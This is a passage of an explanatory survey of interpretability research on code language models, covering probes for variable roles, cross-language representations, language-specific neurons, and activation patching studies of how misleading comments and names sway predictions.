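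The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream to distinguish variables with a given role from similar variables without it. They added a line such as `print(total)` after the update and read the vector at this new occurrence of `total`. The probes had an average precision of 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. However, some of this information is available from the code's text alone. For variables that keep the best value so far, a simple classifier that used only the characters of the code scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes.

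### Reading the role before and after the update

Small edits make a stricter test. Vasson and colleagues collected 1,698 pairs of programs in which an edit removes the role, such as changing `total += result` to `total = result`. Language models reviewed the edits. The measure is paired accuracy, which is how often the probe gives the original a higher score than the edited version:

$$P(s_{\text{original}} > s_{\text{edited}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{original}} = s_{\text{edited}})$$

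A tie counts as half, so a probe that can't see the edit scores 0.5. At one layer of each model, the researchers trained separate probes for three reading positions:

| Position of the vector | Paired accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| The variable's name in the selected statement | 0.495–0.594 |
| The end of that statement | 0.790–0.915 |
| The variable's name in the added line | 0.856–0.920 |

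The low scores in the first row follow from the causal mask. The statements `total += result` and `total = result` are identical up to and including the name `total`, so the vectors at the name are identical at every layer, and the probe has to give them the same score. At the end of the statement, attention heads can also use the operator and the expression after it. Some scores in the first row are slightly above 0.5, presumably because some edits change text before the name, such as the condition of an enclosing `if`.

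A researcher who read only the vector at the variable's name might conclude that these models encode almost nothing about what the update does. Reading the vector at the end of the unmodified statement works nearly as well as using the added line.

A probe can have high paired accuracy and still misclassify a variable's role. With the added line, and averaged over four layers, paired accuracy was 0.813 to 0.877, but the probes still classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role that the edit had removed. For example, if a probe's threshold is 0.5 and it scores the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.7, it ranks the two correctly but misclassifies the edited version. The probe responds to the edit, but other cues that both versions share, such as the loop and the starting value of zero, keep the score high.

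The variable's name is one such cue, but renaming the variables to something neutral lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen variable with the role scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.) The programming language can matter more. For steppers, AUROC was 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript. However, an earlier study that Vasson and colleagues cite found attention heads that convey a variable's type in three languages.

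### Trying to change a role

To find out whether the models use this information when they write code, Vasson and colleagues intervened while the models solved short Python problems that came with tests. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large set. For each role, they picked features that helped predict it and added a feature's direction to the residual stream at every generated token.

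In Gemma 2 2B, adding the direction produced the role in only 10–19% of problems where the reference solution had a variable with that role and the model's own program didn't.

In another experiment, they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction. This often removed the role from programs that had it, but it usually left a program that failed its tests:

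| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

A program that no longer works may lose its accumulator along with everything else, so the third column alone is weak evidence about roles. The last column is more informative, but it must be compared with the effect of random features. The chosen features outperformed random ones by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points when removed and by 0.9 to 1.9 when added, but all six confidence intervals include zero.

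Vasson and colleagues also looked for an intervention strength that would add roles without making programs worse, using either a probe's direction or a feature's. The best strength was zero for ten of the eleven combinations of model and role. The eleventh had only five test problems. The probe's direction added the role in three of them and the feature's direction in four, but each produced only one program that both had the role and passed its tests. A random direction also produced one.

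These results are very different from those for the assignment chains, where swapping 10 or 26 directions usually had the intended effect. One reason may be that the probes work best after the update, when the model has already written the tokens that give the variable its role. The vectors there can't have caused the model to choose those tokens, although they may affect later lines. The models may still use roles even though steering failed. A plan to accumulate a total might involve several directions at different positions, and pushing one direction at every token would be a poor way to change it.

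## Programming languages and English in the intermediate layers

Most code models learn many programming languages at once, along with a lot of English. Java's `int x = 5;` and Python's `x: int = 5` both label `x` as an integer and give it the value 5, but in a different order. A model could process them with separate components, or convert both to a common form and share the later steps. Most of the circuits described so far were studied only on Python code, so they can't show which of these happens.

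### Decoding a translation layer by layer

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a common form while CodeLlama-7B and Llama 3.1 8B translated code. Each prompt contains four short snippets with their translations, such as `public int value = 5;` in Java and `value = 5` in Python, followed by a fifth snippet for the model to translate. The fifth comes from a set of 581 snippets, each available in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, which allows 42 directions of translation. The researchers replaced each predicted token with the correct one before the model predicted the next, so an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions.

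At each of the 32 layers in both models, they took the ten most probable tokens under the logit lens and looked them up in an English dictionary and in lists of keywords and built-in names from 22 programming languages.

| Depth | What the lens returns |
|---|---|
| First half | Probabilities near zero, with some English words among the top ten and fewer programming keywords |
| From about layer 15 | A sharp rise in English words and programming keywords, ahead of the correct token |
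| Later layers | The correct token overtakes them, and their probabilities fall |
| Last layer | The correct token ranks first, with English words and keywords still near the top |

English words had the highest total probability, followed by the keywords of all programming languages together. Among the programming languages, the one the model was writing came first, and C++ and C# came next. The language of the original snippet had less influence.

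In one example, CodeLlama translated a `for` loop from Java to Rust, where two dots (`..`) denote a range of numbers. In the intermediate layers, the lens returned `interval`, `range`, `until` and `ten`. All four are English words. None is a keyword in Java or Rust, but some are keywords or built-in names in other programming languages.

Kargaran and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. It might therefore turn an intermediate `until`, the kind of reading they were looking for, into the `..` that the model eventually writes. The logit lens often works badly in early layers, so the low probabilities in the first half of the model may mean only that the vectors there don't yet resemble tokens.

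### What a decoded English word means

The lens has to return tokens, whatever the vector represents. If a vector represents "every number up to a limit", the closest tokens may be `until` and `range` only because the vocabulary has no token for the idea itself. English tokens in the lens output therefore don't establish that the model translates Java into English and then English into Rust.

The word lists also favour English, because a dictionary contains far more words than the keyword lists and so gives a token more chances to match. C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword lists, which may partly explain why they rank high. Many keywords, such as `for`, `while` and `return`, are also English words. In Llama 3.1, these shared words ranked especially high around layer 23. Many of the correct tokens are variable names, numbers or punctuation, which the lists mostly leave out.

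Kargaran and colleagues didn't run the stronger test of changing the English part of a vector and checking whether the translation changes. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, cite earlier work in which interventions on English representations affected code generation. This suggests that English and code share some directions, but a shared direction doesn't have to encode an English sentence.

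A related claim is that one programming language serves as the model's internal standard. Kargaran and colleagues measured how often a snippet's vector was closer to its own translation than to any other snippet. C# scored best overall, narrowly ahead of Java and the other C-like languages, and Python scored low. Diera and colleagues found two problems with comparisons based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

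- Vectors for unrelated snippets are already very similar. In CodeLlama, their average similarity was at least 0.74 at every layer.
- Similarity depends on length. In some layers of CodeLlama, a language's similarity to English had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average length of its programs.

When they subtracted the average vector and compared only programs of similar length, no programming language was central in all three models they tested. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions of the same set of problems, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Diera and colleagues stress that such distances don't show which language, if any, a model passes through when it generates code.

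### Neurons that respond to one language

Kargaran and colleagues also searched for MLP neurons that specialise in one language. They ran the models on code in eleven languages and on English Wikipedia articles, and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language $z$. They rescaled these frequencies to add up to one, giving $p'_z$, and computed their entropy:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_z p'_z \ln p'_z$$

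A low LAPE means that one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. With three languages, a neuron active on 60% of tokens in Python and 2% of tokens in each of Java and Go has a LAPE of 0.28, while a neuron active on 60% of tokens in all three has a LAPE of 1.10.

Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to a single programming language were mainly in layers 29 to 31, where the model has to choose tokens in the language it is writing.

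Switching off a language's neurons in Llama 3.1 usually harmed predictions in that language more than in others. For C# and Java the difference was small, which suggests that they share more of their neurons with other languages. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly separable neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's extra training on code made its programming neurons more widely shared, but they haven't tested this.

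Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, gave LAPE a harder test. They switched off neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and had it write programs, allowing three attempts at each problem. They also selected neurons by another score, which multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the gradient of the loss. A neuron is active in many places where it makes no difference, and the gradient helps exclude these. The percentages are problems solved:

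| Neurons switched off | Number | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46% | 35% | 41% |
| Python, by LAPE | 2,752 | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| Python, by gradient | 4,656 | 8% | 27% | 9% |
| Random | 4,656 | 38% | 31% | 37% |
| Go, by LAPE | 1,260 | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Go, by gradient | 315 | 45% | 4% | 44% |
| Random | 315 | 48% | 33% | 43% |

The Python neurons that LAPE selected mattered more for JavaScript than for Python, and its Go neurons hardly mattered for Go. When neurons were selected by the gradient score instead, disabling 315 of them was enough to ruin Go while leaving Python almost intact. Disabling the Python neurons selected this way also ruined JavaScript in Llama, but in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it lowered JavaScript only from 98% to 97%. Whether two languages depend on the same neurons therefore varies between models.

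Even the Go result doesn't show that Llama has a separate way of solving problems in Go. A single syntax error makes a program fail every test, so losing neurons that only help write Go's syntax could cause the same collapse, even if the model works out the solution with neurons that all its languages share.

### One head for types in three languages

Attention heads can provide more direct evidence about whether programming languages share a route through the model. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) looked for heads that carry a variable's type to its name. They generated programs in Python, Java and Go, and kept only the heads whose largest attention weight at the variable's name was on its type, in every example in all three languages. Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B all had such heads.

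In Java's `int x`, the type comes directly before the name, so an attention head can look back from `x` to its type at the declaration. In Python's `x: int` and Go's `var x int`, the type comes after the name, so the causal mask allows the head to do this only at a later mention of `x`. A head that always looked back a fixed distance would fail in at least one of these languages. Earlier layers presumably mark the type in a way that the same head can recognise in all three.

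North and colleagues then trained probes to read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name, just after these heads. A probe trained on one language was nearly always right about it, and usually right about the other two. They next set the heads' outputs to zero and used the same probes again:

| Model | Other languages, before | Other languages, after | Python probe on Python, after | Java probe on Java, after | Go probe on Go, after |
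|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.20–0.75 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.25–0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72–0.99 | 0.28–0.56 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Before the ablation, every probe had an accuracy of 1.00 on its own language. Afterwards, the probes transferred much less well between languages, so the heads seem to supply most of the information the languages share. But the Java probes still worked on Java, and two of the three Go probes still worked on Go, so some information about the type must reach the name by another route, in a language-specific form.

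The Python probes lost the most in two of the three models. North and colleagues suggest investigating whether models convert other languages into something like Python. Kargaran and colleagues measured weak alignment between Python and other languages, which does not support this idea.

The ablation tested only what a probe could read, so it doesn't show that the model uses the type when it completes code. The probes were also small neural networks with a hidden layer, which can exploit more complicated clues than linear probes can. The abstract mentions function scope, but the paper tests only variable types and leaves function scope to future work.

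### MLP layers as keys and values

The type-carrying heads move information that is already in the program. A model also needs facts that aren't there, such as which functions the numpy library offers after `np.`. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP layers store such knowledge. In their description, an MLP layer with input vector $x$ computes

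$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

The pattern that a neuron responds to is its key, a row of $K$, and the vector that it adds to the residual stream is its value, the matching row of $V$. (These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes new keys and values for every input.)

In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, each with 2.7 billion parameters. For each of a model's 327,680 keys, they collected the 50 pieces of code that matched it best, then read a sample. Keys in the lowest layers tended to match one keyword or a short sequence of tokens. For example, a key in CodeGen's first layer matched code containing `frame`. Keys in higher layers often matched a topic. One in layer 14 matched calls to mathematical functions and a comment containing an equation. Others matched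 several things with no apparent connection.

To see whether the model depends on these keys, Haider and colleagues set those related to a chosen library or method to zero. In Python and Go, they measured how often the model predicted the right token after the library's name, such as `array` after `np.`. In Java, the model had to predict the method's name itself. They also tested the model on lines that didn't use the target:

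| Model and language | Target | On the target | On other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | `np.` | 61.1% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 58.1% |
| PolyCoder, Go | `log.` | 69.2% → 62.1% | 71.5% → 70.6% |
| PolyCoder, Go | `time.` | 67.2% → 35.4% | 71.5% → 64.6% |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` | 47.7% → 23.5% | 79.8% → 68.9% |

The loss was always larger on the target, so the selected keys do hold some knowledge of it. Haider and colleagues describe the effect on other code as insignificant, but a loss of 11 percentage points is hard to dismiss. The way they identified keys may be part of the problem. `np.` was among the best matches of 114,020 keys, more than a third of the total. Haider and colleagues say they switched off only a small percentage and left out keys with several meanings. Switching off a random set of the same size would have shown how much loss to expect from the number of keys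 alone.

The study analysed each language separately, so it can't show whether the PolyCoder key that matched `for` and `while` loops in Java also matches loops in Go.

### The same calculation in symbols, words and Python

Arithmetic allows a direct comparison because the same calculation can be written in symbols, as a line of Python or as a word problem. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of multiplications in symbols, 97% in Python and 65% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated whether this model and two smaller ones use the same MLP neurons for all three formats.

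They started from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron in it responds to a simple pattern, such as a result between 20 and 40 or an even first number, and the right answer gets the most support when many of these are combined. (The two patterns are illustrations.)

In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe at the final position recovered the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues therefore focused on the final position and layers 16 and above. For each format, they used attribution patching to find candidate neurons and activation patching to rank them, then kept the neurons that ranked high in all three. The overlap between formats was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared.

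They then intervened in three ways:

- **Keeping only the shared neurons.** They replaced all other MLP neurons in these layers with their average activations. For addition and subtraction, roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the correct answer's score. Multiplication and division needed more.
- **Removing only the shared neurons.** The score fell quickly, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect.
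- **Copying activations between formats.** They found calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction. For multiplication it corrected 80–85%. Random neurons corrected almost none.

These results are strong evidence about the end of the calculation, but the copying experiment gives only limited support for Naganna and colleagues' broader conclusion that the errors come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. By the later layers, the activations from the successful run already carry much of the answer, so copying them may just transfer that answer. The failed run could have gone wrong much earlier, for example because attention heads moved the wrong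 number to the final position.

The neurons shared across all three formats don't always have the same role in each. Naganna and colleagues labelled the patterns that each shared neuron responds to. For addition, 54% of these neurons had the same labels in all three formats, but for the other operations only 20–25% did. A neuron can have several labels, and partial agreement was much higher, so the format seems to change only part of what many neurons respond to.

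### How much of the route is shared

A representation shared across languages seems most likely in the middle of the network. Yin and colleagues compared vectors for equivalent functions in different languages and found the highest similarity in layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe identified tokens' grammatical roles least accurately at layer 9, which is also in this range. English words become probable under the lens only around layer 15, so the shared representation may exist before it resembles English. But the vector comparison used plain cosine similarity, which has the weaknesses that Diera and colleagues describe.

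The layers also differ between models. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) paired seven Python constructs with their Rust equivalents. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B shared neurons between the two languages for six of the pairs, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did so for all seven. But the neurons most specific to a construct were concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek.

The best causal evidence comes from *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026). The prompts describe a function and name a programming language, then always end with the same words. Once the model has read the prompt, the researchers block attention to the description. The model then has to write the program from the information its attention heads have already stored in the keys and values at the closing words.

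Suppose the prompt requests a Java function that adds up a number's digits, and the aim is to make the model multiply them instead. Let $\bar Z(f, \lambda)$ be the average stored keys and values for function $f$ in language $\lambda$. The edit is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\Big[\bar Z(\text{multiply}, \lambda) - \bar Z(\text{add}, \lambda)\Big]$$

where the set $\Lambda$ contains other languages but not Java. If the difference between adding and multiplying were specific to each language, adding $\Delta$ would not produce a working Java program.

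In three recent transformers from the Gemma and Qwen families, edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the target language. The researchers could also start with a prompt that specified neither function nor language, add one edit for each, and get the chosen function in the chosen language. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, served as a control and did not respond to the edits.

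The experiment covers four functions, and the models could write all of them with the description blocked. The prompts that supplied the edits also described each function in the same words as the prompts that received them, which probably helped. A model can also predict well without storing a reusable summary in this place. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers on artificial data, and both reached the same loss. Combined edits worked in 99% of trials in the model that could attend to only the last eight tokens, but in 9% of trials in the model with unrestricted attention, which could always attend to the description.

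These edits show that languages share a representation of the function, but they don't identify the heads that produce it because they change many layers at once. For arithmetic, some evidence suggests that the steps before the answer is computed differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite a study that found a small set of attention links that bring the numbers to the final position in plain sums, but the same links were not enough for word problems or code. Two formats can therefore share the neurons that compute an answer and still need partly different heads to supply the numbers.

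## When comments and names contradict the code

Much of the English that a code model reads is in the program's comments and the names of its functions and variables. Python ignores comments, and a programmer can usually rename a variable throughout a function without changing what the function does. But a language model processes comments and names as tokens like any others, so an outdated comment or a misleading name can change its predictions. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in four models and used activation patching to find which positions and layers hold the misleading information.

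### Three versions of each function

Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 short Python snippets in three versions each. This invented snippet resembles one of theirs:

```python
# return True if n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

print(compute(4))
```

| Version | Word in the comment | Test in the code | Actual output | Output the comment suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | `even` | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `True` |
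| Cue-varied | `odd` | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `False` |
| Implementation-varied | `even` | `n % 2 == 1` | `False` | `True` |

A cue is a comment or name that suggests what the code does. The cue-varied version changes only the cue, and the implementation-varied version changes only the code. Either change creates what Abdelsalam and colleagues call a semantic conflict.

Each conflicting version differs from the aligned one in one or two places, and the replacement text has the same number of tokens as the original in all four models. Otherwise, every token after the change would shift. If `odd` took two tokens and `even` took one, the position that holds `2` in one version would hold `%` in the other, and swapping vectors there would mix up two parts of the program.

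Adding random noise to the starting vectors of the important tokens would have been less work. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing the tokens and found that the two methods can identify different parts of a model as important. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers around layer 16 looked especially important with noise but barely stood out with replaced tokens. They suspect that noise produces vectors unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

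The four models are the Python version of CodeLlama 7B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen has 28 layers and the others have 32.

### How often the models follow the cue

The first task was to predict a snippet's output. The table shows the share of correct answers, where correct means what Python actually returns:

| Model | Aligned | Misleading cue | Changed code |
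|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Across the eight comparisons, a conflict lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average. Up to 49% of a model's answers matched the misleading cue, and these often outnumbered the correct ones. But when a function returns `True` or `False`, a wrong answer always matches the misleading cue. A match is more informative when the output is a number or a string, because many other wrong answers are possible.

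The misleading cues provide the cleaner evidence because the code and the correct answer stay the same, so only the cue can have caused the extra errors. The number of snippets CodeLlama got right fell from 40 to 20, and the reported effect size implies that no snippet went from wrong to right.

Changing the code also changes the correct answer, so a model that overlooks the new `1` and repeats its old answer appears to follow the comment. The reported effect size implies that Mistral's answers went from right to wrong on 24 snippets and from wrong to right on 6. A model that repeated the same answer for both versions would produce changes in both directions. Some of the errors in the last column may therefore come from missing a small edit, regardless of the comment.

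The 39.7 points also don't estimate how often outdated comments mislead models in practice, because Abdelsalam and colleagues selected pairs that had misled a model. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and followed the cue in the conflicting one.

Other studies found the same tendency in larger models. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced a program's local names with names from an unrelated program. The models they tested, including Llama 3 70B and the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2, often gave answers that fitted the borrowed names. Names mattered less when the models had to infer a variable's type and the surrounding code revealed it.

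*CodeCrash* (2025) inserts false comments at loops, assignments and return statements, such as a claim that the program never fills a variable. These comments also made 17 models worse at predicting program outputs, though larger and newer models were less affected. The four models in the patching study date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may make fewer such errors.

### Scoring a swapped vector

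To find where the misleading information goes, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched single residual vectors from one version of a snippet (the source) into a run of the other (the destination). They did this for every layer and position from the first difference onwards, counting neighbouring tokens that changed together as one position.

Like Zhang and Nanda, they scored each swap by its recovery, the fraction of the gap in logit difference that the swap closes. The logit difference is between the source's answer and the destination's. If the source comment says `odd` and the destination comment says `even`, the source's answer is `False` and the destination's is `True`.

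The score can exaggerate small effects. If the comment changes the logit difference by only 0.02, a swap that changes it by 0.01 has a recovery of 0.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore required a gap of at least 0.1 logits between the two runs. This threshold is still low, because a gap of 0.1 changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by only about 10%.

They discarded every combination of layer and position with a recovery below 0.3. An intermediate token that passes this threshold at some layer is a carrier token. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 gave similar results.

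### From the changed word to the final position

In the parity example, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched vectors from the `odd` version into the `even` version in Qwen2.5 7B. High recovery appeared in three places:

1. In an early layer, at the changed word.
2. In later layers, at the `0` of the parity test.
3. In the last layers, at the final position.

The `0` is the same token in both versions, so its starting vector is identical. Its later vectors can differ only because attention heads have brought in information from the comment, directly or through tokens in between. Replacing the vector at the `0` with the one from the `odd` run moves the prediction towards `False`, although the code still tests for even numbers. Some of the comment's effect on the answer is therefore present at the `0`, which is part of the code that determines the answer.

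The swap doesn't show what the vector at `0` represents. It may contain a copy of the word `odd`, which a later layer compares with the test, or the model may already have combined the comment with the code into something like "returns true for odd numbers". Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) similarly explains, using names in a sentence, that residual patching tracks where a piece of information is and that different computations can produce the same pattern.

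Abdelsalam and colleagues made 720 comparisons, from 45 snippets, two kinds of conflict, four models and two directions of patching. For each position, they took the highest recovery at any layer. These are the medians:

| Position | Layer with the best recovery | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Changed text | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens | about 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Final position | about 23–26 | 1.00 |

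The 720 comparisons contained 2,640 carrier tokens, an average of 3.67 each. But the median was one, so at least half of the comparisons had one carrier or none, and a smaller number had many. The `0` in the parity example is a clear case of a single carrier, but not every snippet has a single carrier. Patching in the opposite direction gave similar results.

### How much of the pattern the method guarantees

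The high scores in the first and last rows come mostly from the method. If two prompts differ in one place, swapping the starting vector there turns one prompt into the other, so the recovery is exactly 1. Swapping the vector at the final position after the last layer also always gives exactly 1. Since Abdelsalam and colleagues report the best score over all layers, these two medians could hardly have been far below 1.

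*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar late peak when patching models that answer factual questions, and describes it as expected for this reason. In Nanda's example, where one name in a sentence changes, the two main places were also the changed name and the final position, and the information moved between them around layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small.

The best layers at these two positions are also less precise than they look. If recovery stays close to 1 over several early layers, small fluctuations determine which of them is highest, so nothing special need happen at layer 2. The same applies to layers 23 to 26 at the final position.

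Even the order of the three rows partly results from the method. A carrier token has the same starting vector in both versions, so swapping that vector changes nothing. Swapping its vector after the last layer also changes nothing, because no later component uses it. Its recovery must therefore peak in between.

The method doesn't guarantee that carriers exist or that there are so few of them. The information could have gone directly from the comment to the final position, or spread thinly over the whole function. The most informative results are therefore that there are only a few carriers and that their best layers are about a third of the way through the network.

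The median recovery of 0.52 excludes every token below 0.3. Ten tokens with a recovery of 0.1 each would not appear in the results, even if their combined effect were large. In comparisons with no carrier, the information may have passed through several weak tokens like these or gone directly to the final position.

The pattern may also be unrelated to conflict. Abdelsalam and colleagues always compared an aligned version with a conflicting one. If they had compared two aligned programs, one testing for even numbers and the other for odd, changes in the comment and the code might have travelled through the network in the same way. The swaps show where in the network the changed text has an effect, but not how the model resolves a conflict between the comment and the code.

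Comparing cases where a model followed the cue with cases where it did not would be a more direct way to study this decision. The reported medians pool the two, because the score compares the same two answers whichever one the model gave. If the `0` carried the comment's meaning only when the model answered incorrectly, that would be evidence that this token helps cause the error.

### Unit tests that copy the wrong behaviour

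In the second task, the models wrote three test cases for each function. A test case contains an assertion such as `assert compute(4) == True`, which fails if the function returns anything else. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran the assertions and measured how many passed.

When the cues in a snippet agreed with its code, 78–90% of assertions passed. A misleading cue lowered the pass rate by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and changed code lowered it by 30.3 to 43.9 points. Between 18% and 42% of assertions matched the cue and failed, while 9–23% matched neither interpretation.

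Up to 15% of the tests passed but would also have passed under the other interpretation. Suppose a comment says that a function adds two numbers, but the code multiplies them. The assertion `compute(2, 2) == 4` passes either way, so the programmer doesn't find out that the comment and the code disagree. The models chose the inputs themselves, so some of their tests missed the conflict like this.

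A failing assertion may be correct. If the comment says `even` and the code tests for odd numbers, the code may contain a bug. An assertion based on the comment would expose the bug, while one based on the code would confirm the wrong behaviour. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that neither the comment nor the code is automatically authoritative. The pass rates therefore measure agreement with the code, and the value of the tests depends on what the programmer intended.

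To patch this task, they gave the model its own test case up to the expected value, for example `assert compute(4) ==`, and compared the logits of the two possible values. They left out assertions for which both interpretations give the same value. The tokens that the model had written itself now formed an additional stage:

| Position | Layer with the best recovery | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|
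| Changed text | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carriers in the prompt | about 8–10 | 0.54 |
| Carriers in the generated test | about 11–13 | 0.54 |
| Final position | last layer | 1.00 |

On average, 2.35 tokens in the prompt and 1.64 in the generated test passed the threshold for carriers, or about 5% of the available positions in each part.

The later peak in the generated test would fit a relay, in which the information moves first to a token such as the `0` and then to a token in the assertion. But the generated tokens could also attend to the comment directly, a few layers later than the prompt tokens do. The position of the carriers doesn't show which route the information takes.

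### From positions to attention heads

Swapping whole residual vectors doesn't show which heads moved the information. For the chains of assignments, Wu and colleagues also patched single heads. Abdelsalam and colleagues left that to future work.

Even the route from the comment through the `0` to the final position is a hypothesis. The final position might get most of its information directly from the comment, while the `0` only strengthens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't show whether a component passes a signal on or amplifies one that also travels directly. To test this, one could change the comment to `odd` while holding the vectors at `0` at their values from the `even` run. If the model still answered as if the comment said `even`, most of the information would have to pass through the `0`.

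Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate ordinary patching, could narrow the search for the heads. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the approximation was good for the outputs of single heads but poor for whole residual vectors.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses a method on ordinary text that could be a next step for code. The study patches attention outputs at a list of answer options, then examines a few "decision heads" at the final position. One test inserts only the attention patterns that the patch produced in these heads. Another applies the patch but holds the heads' patterns at their original values. The patterns accounted for a substantial part of the patch's effect, so the patch changed the answer partly by changing where these heads attended. The same tests could show whether a misleading comment changes where the heads at the final position attend in the code,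 or only the information they read there.

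## Internal differences between correct and incorrect generated code

Abdelsalam and colleagues could trace errors because they had planted the misleading comments and names themselves. When a model writes a program that fails its tests, researchers don't know the cause in advance, so they have compared activations from successful and failed attempts. They make three claims that need different evidence. Activations *predict* errors if they differ on average between correct and incorrect code. They *locate* an error only if they distinguish the faulty line from the correct lines around it. Changing them *repairs* errors if it corrects code more often than a random change would, without breaking programs that already worked.

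### Rewriting a prediction as a graph of features

An attribution graph represents a next-token prediction as a network of features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method, which replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few features active at a time. The graph's nodes are these features, the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes that represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

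An edge estimates how much one node contributes to a later one:

$$w_{ij} = a_i\; v_{\text{in},j}^{\top}\, J_{ij}\, v_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the source feature, $v_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction it writes, and $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction the later feature reads. $J_{ij}$ describes how the network transforms a vector between the two features, with attention weights fixed at their values from this run. For example, a hypothetical feature at the `<=` of a loop condition might have an activation of 4. If a head gives `<=` an attention weight of 0.5, and each unit of activation would add 0.3 to a feature at the final position with an attention weight of 1, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

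A list of important heads shows which components moved information, but not what information they moved. In CodeLlama, for example, L30H0 reads from the innermost open call, but it is unclear whether the vector there holds a count of parentheses. If the transcoder had learned a feature for such a count, an attribution graph would show it as a node and include the MLP steps that produced it. But each edge sums the contributions of all heads, so the graph doesn't show which head moved the information. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Researchers can check an edge with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that also lets them set a feature to any value and rerun the model.

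### One graph for each line

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, used this library to look for signs of errors in code by Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. The model solved problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and translations of the same problems into Java and C++. He and colleagues built one graph per line of code, for 1,447 lines of Python, 3,126 of Java and 3,423 of C++. They kept only the most influential nodes and summarised each graph with three groups of numbers:

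- **Size and confidence:** the number of active features, the number of feature and error nodes that survive pruning, and how sure the model is of its next token.
- **Activity:** how strongly the features are active, which layers they are in, and how much influence comes from error nodes.
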